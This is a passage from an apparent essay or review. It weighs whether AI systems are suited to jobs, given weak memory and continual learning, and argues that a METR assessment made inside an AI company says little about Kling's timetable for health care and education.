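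He also allows that these faults may hide a deeper reason AI is unsuited to jobs, or that poor memory and an inability to keep learning may hold AI back. Either would support Kling's case. An employee has to learn how an organization works and notice what needs doing without being asked, and simulated exercises with fixed criteria for success are a poor way to teach that.

METR's assessment hardly bears on Kling's timetable for health care and education, because METR measured progress inside an AI company. A hospital that wants to treat more patients with the same staff has to change how its doctors and nurses spend their day, and a school has to do the same with its teachers.
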